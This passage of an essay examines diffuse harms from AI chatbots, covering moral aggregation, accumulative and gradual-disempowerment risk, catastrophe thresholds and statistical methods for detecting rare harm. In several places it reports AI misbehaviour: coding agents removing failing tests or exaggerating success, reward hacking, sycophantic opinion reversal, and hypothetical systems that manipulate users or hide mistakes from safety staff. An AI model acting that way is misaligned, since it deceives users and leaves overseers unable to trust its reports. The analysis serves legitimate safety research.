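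*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects also can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the risk was acceptable to everyone beforehand, an injured person seems to have no complaint left.

In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that judging by prospects fits many intuitions about whether to save the greater number or those most at risk, but doubts that it can fit all of them. Judging by prospects gives extra protection to users whose risk is known to be high. For example, someone with signs of psychosis who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of a serious episode has a stronger objection beforehand than someone whose risk is 1 in a million.

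For a model with hundreds of millions of users, outcomes are the better guide to scattered harm. Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. Small risks matter when they are repeated often enough, and wide use of a model repeats them constantly. Judging by outcomes need not rule out every risky model, because withdrawing a useful one could expose other people to serious injuries that its advice would have prevented.

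### Benefits and consent

Adding harms together is much less controversial within one life. A person may accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache, because the same person gets both the pain and the relief. Taurek's objection also no longer applies when one person has all the headaches.

Some philosophers doubt that enough minor harm can outweigh something terrible, even in one life. Temkin claims that mild discomfort throughout a life, however long, is preferable to two years of torture. Norcross responds by imagining a life of tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, tedious work, a lumpy bed and a constant hangnail. That life might not be worth living, although it contains nothing like torture, whereas a long and otherwise happy life might be worth living despite two years of torture. The example shows that minor miseries together can ruin a life, but it doesn't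 prove that a hangnail alone could ever be as bad as torture.

A benefit to the victim can make up for a harm in a way that a benefit to someone else can't. If a chatbot wastes a minute of a user's time but saves them an hour, the user is better off overall. If it injures one user and prevents an equal injury to a stranger, the total harm is unchanged, but the injured user gets nothing in return. Even the user who saves an hour can object to the wasted minute if the developer could easily have avoided it.

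Consent doesn't usually make an injury less painful, so it barely changes a simple total of harm. It matters more on Scanlon's approach, because people have a weaker objection to a harm if they accepted the risk for their own benefit, understood it, and had a reasonable alternative. People who choose a flattering chatbot for company may meet those conditions, but people who mistake its flattery for an objective opinion do not. Users also can't consent for others, such as a sister whom the chatbot wrongly blames for a quarrel.

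## Whether accumulated harm belongs with catastrophes

A harm can be very large without being a catastrophe. Road accidents kill more people in most years than natural disasters, but governments manage them with speed limits and seat belts rather than treating them as an emergency. Diffuse harms from AI might be similar. The label matters because companies and legislators reserve their strictest measures for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the most dangerous level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

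Some researchers argue that accumulated harm could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition excludes this, because he uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and not for "any combination of events that is bad in sum". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this definition and argues that it obscures accumulation as a second route to the same outcome.

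### How small disruptions could cause a collapse

In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disables humanity. In her alternative, accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

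Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

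Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and that the result will be bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to deal with problems. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which makes governments less effective. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

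Bales describes three possible outcomes of accumulated harm: a few people or countries gain extreme and lasting power, institutions hand so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in control, or a power-seeking AI takes over a society too weak to resist.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the strength of the interaction. Suppose one unit of harm weakens society enough to cause r further units, which in turn cause r² units, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

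1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the total is 2 units, and at r = 0.9 it is 10. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody has measured r for the harms that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe.

Accumulated harm may be less likely to become catastrophic than Kasirzadeh and Bales suggest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes feedback that makes harm worse but leaves out feedback that limits it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. Bales recognizes that a dramatic AI accident could prompt careful regulation that would also reduce other harms. He sets such effects aside because he wants to explore how things might go badly wrong, and he claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate.

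Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest at its last step, where the collapse becomes permanent. Earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid shows only that a shock can spread worldwide, and most of the disrupted economies recovered. Bales's argument has a similar weakness. Disinformation plausibly makes unemployment harder to manage, but it is far more difficult to show that the combination would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

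Most of the harms in both accounts come from misuse or from the wide adoption of AI. Misaligned models would contribute mainly by misleading people, one cause among many. The cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes would probably meet California's single-incident threshold. Her argument is therefore that such a threshold doesn't count the years of decline that made the attack so destructive.

### Losing influence without a collapse

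Gradual disempowerment needs no final shock. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The argument then runs as follows:

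1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
2. Companies and governments adopt it, because those that hold back lose out to competitors.
3. Institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
4. Failures spread from one system to another, for instance when companies spend their AI profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
5. People permanently lose the power to change course, and may eventually be unable to secure food, land or energy.

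Kulveit and colleagues compare the third step to countries that live on oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less answerable to them. The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but this could make the problem worse, because citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their work.

The last step is the least certain. People would still have votes, savings and most of the jobs when the process began, so they would have many chances to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the failure of one defence puts pressure on the others, and that competition punishes any company or country that slows down. Jedlička thinks it unlikely that people would stay so passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American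 screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which would make a worldwide loss of control less likely. But he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, which makes this history better evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people as a whole could lose influence even if no model were misaligned and every system did exactly as its owner asked. Most gradual disempowerment is therefore an effect of adoption, and limiting the behaviour of individual models would do little to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that because no single agent or event causes gradual loss of control, much of the work of managing it has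 to come later, in how societies introduce AI and whether they meet people's economic needs.

Misaligned assistants could still speed up the process. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If an assistant distorts its user's beliefs or values but makes the user more productive, the distorted work could outcompete undistorted work. Their study of Claude found some users who might be open to such influence. Some asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and say how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

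Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear and could be a change in who submitted ratings. The study also doesn't show that people who defer to an assistant do better at work than those who don't, and the argument depends most on that claim.

### Harms that safety work overlooks

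Li and colleagues make a more modest claim, the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a long history of use, because it concentrates on vivid disasters, identifiable incidents and single answers. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no comparable record. It is also hard to tell whether using a chatbot made someone lonely or they started using it because they were lonely. Before researchers can measure a gradual change, they have to decide which outcome to track, for how long and against what comparison.

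Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that combines flattery, loss of privacy and manipulation. Agreeable replies could encourage a user to return and disclose more. The system could then infer the user's relationships and insecurities from separate conversations and exploit them to steer the user toward a hidden aim. This last step has the least support because it requires a system with a concealed objective, and they acknowledge that no study has established the whole sequence. They also describe a four-week randomized trial in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to participants' well-being or other outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been worse off for other reasons.

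Li and colleagues argue that accumulated harms can be important even when they are hard to see, but they don't claim that these harms are as severe as existential ones. Their argument is right, and it is a good reason to study long-term use. It doesn't by itself justify treating the harms as catastrophes, because being hard to see isn't evidence that a harm is important.

### The case for narrow thresholds

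The best reason to keep catastrophe thresholds narrow is that some events can't be corrected after they happen. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, so developers have to prevent its release. OpenAI's condition that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy reflects this reasoning. Its framework also requires a plausible path to severe harm, tests that can measure the capability, and an outcome that existing tools couldn't produce. Sycophancy might meet some of these conditions, since researchers can measure it and understand how it could hurt people, but retraining can usually reduce it.

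Narrow thresholds are also easier to enforce. A court can establish whether an explosion killed more than 50 people, but it would struggle to decide whether, or how much, a chatbot had damaged public trust. If the law counted that damage as a catastrophe, cautious companies might withdraw useful products while others denied causing any. A regulator could also use such a vague standard against companies it disliked.

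OpenAI also defends its high bar on the grounds that the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. Staff who must assess every harmful behavior of a model have less time to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Ordinary harms already fall under other laws, such as those on unsafe products and misleading advertising.

Finally, societies adapt. People have learned to recognize spam and some of the tricks of social media, a process that Kulveit and colleagues compare to developing antibodies. But they warn that this learning has been slow and painful, and that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

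The argument about attention supports separating the two kinds of risk, but not ignoring one of them. A company can have one process for events it must prevent and another for harms it must monitor. OpenAI already has two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it assesses systemic risks under the EU's Code of Practice, while its Preparedness Framework still defines its approach to the most serious risks. But a risk that is handled separately can end up neglected. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

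### Whether mistakes can be corrected

The case for narrow thresholds depends heavily on the assumption that developers can correct diffuse harms in time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has examined this for situations he calls "low-stakes", in which no small number of decisions matters much, so only a model's average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then watch what the model does, retrain it on the results and repeat the process before the losses become serious, without having to foresee every mistake.

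Christiano's target for such a system is that its total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the model makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the limit is about 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and about 10,000 after a million. The average loss per decision therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the model learns. Mathematicians can prove limits like this for simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

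Most diffuse harms look low-stakes because no single conversation does much of the total damage, but that total depends heavily on how long the problem goes uncorrected. The hypothetical flaw described earlier, which causes 800 serious injuries a year, would injure about 15 people if the developer fixed it after a week and 8,000 if nobody noticed it for ten years.

Retraining fails if nobody measures the harm, because it improves only what the developer's objective captures. A model can pass every test while making people slightly worse at judging their own quarrels. Christiano also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

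It also fails if the training signal rewards the harm. The formula above assumes that the developer can judge accurately how good each decision was. If the signal instead favours a choice that is worse by b every time, the resulting loss is proportional to the number of decisions, growing as b × T. With b = 0.05, the loss over a million decisions is 50,000, five times the limit in the example. More training doesn't help, because the model is learning what the signal rewards. Sycophancy carries this risk, since users often give flattering answers a thumbs-up.

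Even a perfect repair may not undo harm a model has already done. Retraining a chatbot can't bring back someone who died after stopping a medicine on its advice, or change the result of an election it influenced. A developer can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters. Early choices can also become hard to reverse as more comes to depend on them. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauges, which Britain settled by law in 1846, and suggests that early decisions about training data and alignment may leave similar traces in later models.

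The GPT-4o rollback is evidence for both sides. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, but it had released the flawed one because users liked it.

### Which harms resemble catastrophes

Whether a harm is permanent should be judged by whether society as a whole could stop it and recover. Permanent harm to individuals can't be what distinguishes a catastrophe, because every death is permanent, including a death on the road. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which people express what they want, institutions act on it, and people respond to the results. A harm that damages this loop makes other mistakes harder to correct, including mistakes about AI.

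The table sorts five diffuse harms on this basis.

| Harm | What remains after a repair | Effect on society's ability to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted time and trivial errors | Almost nothing | Very small |
| Flattery that damages relationships | Some lasting estrangement | Small, unless many people stop listening to others |
| Scattered deaths and serious injuries | Permanent harm to the victims, but few new ones | Small |
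| A political bias that decides a close election | The result, usually until the next election | Large if the winner weakens courts or later elections |
| AI agents that hide their mistakes from safety staff | Unsafe systems that people already rely on | Large and direct |

The harms in the top three rows are ordinary kinds of harm, however large they become. A chatbot that injured 800 people a year would be comparable to a dangerous medicine, not an existential threat. Regulators can restrict or withdraw such a medicine once they identify the problem.

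But under SB 53, a single incident that kills or seriously injures 51 people can count as catastrophic, even though society recovers from accidents of that size. Irreversibility therefore can't explain why the law covers 51 victims of one incident but not 800 people injured in separate incidents. Two better explanations are that a single-incident threshold is easier to enforce and that a model able to cause one such incident could cause a much larger one. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't show that the 800 injuries matter less.

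Election bias could belong in either group. A government that wins narrowly because of a biased chatbot can do great harm, but voters can normally remove it a few years later. If it uses its term to disable the courts or rig future elections, the chatbot's small bias will have contributed to harm that voters can't easily reverse. The evidence that a model's absorbed bias changes votes is still weak, so it makes sense to watch for the effect without assuming it exists.

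The last row comes closest to a catastrophe. AI companies increasingly rely on models to write code, run experiments and check other models. In the programming sessions that Transluce studied, agents sometimes removed a failing test or exaggerated their success. If agents did this regularly in safety work, a company could believe that its systems were much safer than they were. It might then release a dangerous model, or fail to notice that its monitoring had stopped working. Each removed test would do little harm, but together they could disable the process of correction that the case for narrow thresholds depends on.

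## Detecting harm that no single case reveals

Developers can correct a diffuse harm only after someone notices it, and each case on its own may look like bad luck. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot would have a serious psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and a flaw raises that to 11. Among a billion users, the flaw causes 10,000 extra episodes a year. But a doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see one episode about every five years without the flaw and about every four and a half years with it.

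### How many users a study needs

A researcher could look for the flaw by giving one group of users the flawed model and another group a repaired one, then counting the episodes in each. The number of people required per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 10 and 11 per 100,000, n is about 16 million. Groups of that size would have about 1,600 and 1,760 episodes. The gap is 160, and chance alone typically shifts it by about 58.

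| What the study measures | Difference to detect | Size of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer on a rating scale | 0.2 standard deviations | 390 people |
| A serious illness | 10 or 20 per 100,000 people | 235,000 people |
| A rare kind of bad reply | 76 or 84 per 100,000 conversations | 2 million conversations |
| A serious illness | 10 or 11 per 100,000 people | 16 million people |
| A serious injury | 10 or 11 per million people | 165 million people |

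The experiments on flattery and persuasion measured attitudes, so a few hundred people per group were enough. The last row is the hypothetical flaw described earlier, which injures 800 people a year among 800 million users. A trial would have to include 40% of those users to detect it.

No university could run a trial with 32 million people, since paying them even $10 each would cost $320 million. The largest AI companies could do it by splitting a few percent of their users between two versions of a model, but they rarely learn what happens after a user closes the chat. Hospitals and insurers know who fell ill, but usually not who used which chatbot. Someone would have to link the two sets of records, with the users' permission, and keep the trial going for a year. A one-month trial would record a twelfth as many episodes per person, so each group would need about 200 million people.

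### Why rare states are hard to classify

Companies could instead look for signs of illness in the conversations themselves. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test that flags 99% of the people who show these signs and clears 99% of those who don't would correctly flag 693 of those 700. It would also wrongly flag 9,993 of the other 999,300, so only about 6.5% of the people it flagged would show the signs.

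OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Fourteen for every correct one may be tolerable if the chatbot responds by mentioning a helpline, but not if the company calls the police.

A researcher who wants only the total could subtract the expected false alarms, but would need to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Assuming 1% when the real rate is 1.1% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.17%, more than double the true figure. If the real rate is 0.9%, the estimate falls below zero. Changes over time are also hard to track, because a 10% rise in the number of people with the signs would increase the number of alarms by only 0.6%.

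Testing everyone flagged a second time would raise the share of correct alarms to 87%, if the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But two language models may well misread the same joke or the same passage of a novel, and then the second test would remove few of the false alarms.

### Tests before release

The test questions that developers give a model before release easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million replies has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures. Researchers sample many answers to each test question, estimate the probability that the question produces a bad answer, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst cases in full-scale use.

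Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Its estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

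The method has weaknesses. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in one form of reward hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seemed to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behaved. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Because the simulation produces one reply at a time, it may also miss how a user and a model influence each other over a long conversation.

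Tests can also miss distress when users reveal it gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compared conversations that concentrated the signs of distress with conversations that scattered them among ordinary talk about work or study. The two Claude models in the study met support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of the concentrated conversations and 59% to 87% of the scattered ones. The gap was larger for other models. A developer that tests only with obvious crises will therefore overestimate how well its model handles distress that emerges gradually.

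### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new model to a random share of users and compares them with everyone else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. A staged rollout is therefore much better than comparing users before and after a release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's life than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI may change a model's standing instructions during that time.

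A rollout shows only what the company measures. In its A/B test of the April 2025 update, OpenAI could have compared how often each version confirmed users' false beliefs, as well as how much users liked each version. The most severe distortions in Anthropic's study of Claude affected 0.076% of conversations. Detecting a rise of about a tenth in the rate of a behaviour that rare takes about 2 million conversations with each version. A large company has that many in a day. It would need more if the same users appeared repeatedly, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

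To detect slow harms, the company has to keep both versions running for as long as the harm takes to develop. Some harms also spread from one group to the other. If the flawed model persuades a user to break with a sister who uses the repaired one, both of them suffer and the comparison understates the damage. The comparison would miss harm to an election altogether, because both groups vote in the same one.

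A company could partly make up for missing medical records by releasing a model region by region in random order. Health authorities could then compare hospital admissions between regions without seeing any conversations. But admissions also vary between regions for many other reasons, so the comparison would reveal only fairly large effects.

### Analysing conversations in private

Once a model is in wide use, its conversations are the richest evidence of how it behaves, but they contain much private information. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in these conversations without having employees read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first summarizes each conversation and notes features such as its topic and length. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see only these groups,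 arranged from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, the model omits private details again when it describes a group, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. In a separate test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio sorted 94% into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

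Discarding small groups protects privacy but can hide scattered harm. If a model endangered a dozen people in an unusual way, their conversations might form a group too small to keep. Summaries can also expose personal information. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that an email address left in a summary about anxiety medicine could link a person to a mental-health problem. It recommends considering differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that readers can learn almost nothing about any one person from them. The noise barely changes a count of a million but can obscure a count of ten.

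Sharma and colleagues used Clio for their study of disempowerment. Their first, cheaper filter passed almost 90% of the conversations that showed at least moderate signs of a problem to a more careful classifier and missed the rest. Privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so they could see a belief grow more extreme within one chat but not across months of separate chats.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) concluded in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that companies cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. They look instead for eight kinds of risky behaviour by the model, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, and promising always to agree with the user. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model judges the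 flagged ones. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the system's alarms were right when tested against human labels, and it found 76% of the real cases.

A single flagged reply means little, since a chatbot that writes "I'm sad to hear that" may just be polite, but repeated ones are more informative. Akpinar and colleagues examined 705 conversations from a study of delusions. For each of the seven risky behaviours that occurred often enough to measure, they found that a reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the behaviour if the previous reply had shown it. This pattern could help a company find conversations that are going wrong, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts harm to users.

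The system can't measure how common the behaviours are. In about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the share flagged ranged from 0.4% to 3.8% depending on the detector. The researchers checked only flagged replies by hand, so they don't know how many cases the detectors missed in real conversations.

### Catching sycophancy as it happens

A detector that recognized harmful flattery immediately could warn the user before the flattery did damage. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single reply is enough to detect it in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They focused on one clear form, in which a model reverses its opinion just because the user prefers the opposite.

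Researchers asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice. If a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, they counted that verdict as settled. They then opened new conversations in which the user expressed the opposite preference without giving any argument, and recorded whether the verdict changed. This produced 290,460 replies. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict 5% of the time and Mistral 7B 56%. More capable models reversed theirs less often. The reversal rate was 39% on education, 32% on relationships and 13% on health.

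Recognizing a reversal from the reply alone was difficult. The best type of detector was right 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and detectors did little better than guessing on one of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna. They also did worse on families of models they hadn't trained on. Training on several families at once helped. A detector trained this way would score a sycophantic reply higher than an ordinary one about 79% of the time when both came from GPT models it hadn't trained on.

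Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by telling the models not to mention the user's preference and by not showing the detector the question. A developer can much more easily ask its own model the same question with and without the preference and compare the answers. Neither method would catch a chatbot that praises someone's conduct in a quarrel without reversing any opinion, and the evidence of harm is strongest for that kind of flattery.

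### Following people over time

Researchers have to question users repeatedly to learn what happens to them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported more desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, but not after three.

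The random assignment matters because distressed people may seek out chatbots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 people are very lonely. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. Each year 10% of the lonely people and 2% of the others become depressed, and the chatbot makes no difference to either group. Then 6.4% of heavy users become depressed, compared with 3.0% of everyone else, so heavy use appears to double the risk. Loneliness is a confounder here, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

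Researchers can reduce confounding by measuring loneliness before people start using the chatbot and comparing people who were equally lonely. But they can't measure everything that matters. Someone may turn to a chatbot in the week their marriage breaks down, which a survey three months earlier would not have predicted. Confounding can also hide harm. If people who look after their health are quicker to try new technology, users could seem as healthy as non-users even while the chatbot hurts some of them.

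Surveying the same people twice at least shows which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used this method and found no direct link between how intensely people used a social chatbot at first and their later well-being (the estimated effect was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.09). It also reports an indirect link, in which sustained companionship with a chatbot is associated with less human contact, which is associated with lower well-being. But the direct estimates cover only people still using the chatbot at the second survey, so they leave out anyone who quit because it made them miserable or because they had recovered.

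Long studies are the best way to detect gradual changes in mood, habits and relationships, but they are too small to detect rare injuries. A trial with 400 people per group would probably detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in average loneliness, but at the rates in the opening example, it would most likely include no psychotic episodes.

### Counting incidents in the news

Incident databases cover the whole world and cost little to run, but their counts are hard to interpret. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects more media scrutiny. Since 2023, more than a third of the incidents have involved an AI system from an unidentified developer.

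Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of reported cases depends on how many people use AI, how often it harms them and how much of the harm gets reported. If use tripled, the rate of harm per user halved and journalists became twice as likely to report each case, the count would triple even though AI had become safer for each user.

Their search for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it shows how little such counts can reveal. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while they estimated that the United States had 2.4 million and 4 million such conversations in those years. Of the 12 entries, only six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were general stories, including one about OpenAI's own statistics. Because of two of the general stories, the 12 entries represented anywhere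 from 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

Gradual harms hardly appear in the two databases that Li and colleagues used for their study of 499 incidents. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Overreliance and addiction each appeared once in the study. The databases are still useful for discovering that a kind of harm exists and how it can happen, which a count of flagged replies cannot do.

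### Learning from individual reports

Reports become much more informative when an analyst knows who could have made them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a method for finding groups of people whom a system harms unusually often. Anyone who believes the system has hurt them can submit a report. For each group, such as women over 65, the analyst compares two numbers:

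- the reference rate, which is the group's share of everyone who uses the system
- the group's share of the reports

The method raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a group's share of reports is more than β times its reference rate. The analyst chooses β, the over-representation factor. If β is 2 and a group makes up 10% of users, the method tests whether the group accounts for more than 20% of reports.

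A group can also be over-represented because its members complain more readily. If the analyst assumes that no group files more than b times the population's average number of reports per actual harm, then a group that exceeds the limit β must suffer harm at least β/b times as often as average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The analyst can't determine b from the reports alone, so this conclusion depends on the assumption being right.

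An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test every week, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, has roughly a 30% chance of a false alarm within a year. A sequential test avoids this by using a threshold that stays valid however often the analyst checks.

One of the sequential tests that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets a little of it on every new report coming from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly at the limit. In the example with a limit of 20%, a moderate bet multiplies the money by 1.4 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it doesn't. At the limit, the average result is

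0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

so the analyst can't expect to gain. If the group's true share is 40%, the money grows by about 7% per report over the long run. The method raises an alarm when the money reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, that is $290, which would take about 80 reports. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290, so across all 29 groups the chance of any false alarm stays below 10%. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

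They tested the method on mortgage data from three large American lenders, simulating complaints from people who had been refused a loan. They wanted to find groups in which applicants with low debt relative to their income were often refused. With β at 1.2 and 115 groups, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. The first groups it flagged actually faced such refusals 65% to 70% more often than average. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. A quicker approximate test was less reliable. Under one pattern of complaints, with β at 1.6, the groups it flagged had a risk only 5% above average.

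The method's main limitation for diffuse harm is that it finds differences between groups. If a chatbot harms everyone equally, no group is over-represented and the method raises no alarm, however large the total harm. An analyst could get around this by grouping reports by model instead of by type of person. A model that accounts for 20% of use but 50% of reported delusions is worth investigating, although it may simply have attracted more publicity or more distressed users. Both versions detect only harms that people recognize, so they would miss someone who mistook flattery for an honest opinion.

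### Lessons from drug safety

Medicine has used individual reports in this way for decades. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health workers. In 2021 it helped establish that Covid vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. Doctors first described the suspected link in individual patients, and larger studies later confirmed who was most at risk.

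Dai and colleagues ran their method on the same reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, two days before regulators authorized the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. The researchers think such a test might have identified the problem with less data than doctors used, but they had the advantage of already knowing to look for myocarditis.

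The harm from the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, took much longer to establish. The drug went on sale in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen, but the manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew the drug only in 2004, after another trial showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. By then tens of millions of people had taken it.

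Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking rofecoxib had little reason to blame the drug. Myocarditis in a healthy 20-year-old is unusual enough to make a doctor look for a cause. Most diffuse harms from chatbots are like the heart attacks, because quarrels, loneliness and bad investments are common without AI, and reports of them would reveal little unless the increase were enormous. Research on flattery also faces a problem similar to the dispute over naproxen, since part of the apparent harm from a sycophantic chatbot may reflect the effect of the critical one that researchers compared it with.

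Drug monitoring has other advantages over AI monitoring. A vaccine dose has a date and a batch number, while a chatbot user may have had 500 conversations with four versions of a model. Health agencies also know roughly how many people of each age received a vaccine, but AI companies hold most of the comparable figures for chatbots.

### Who controls the data

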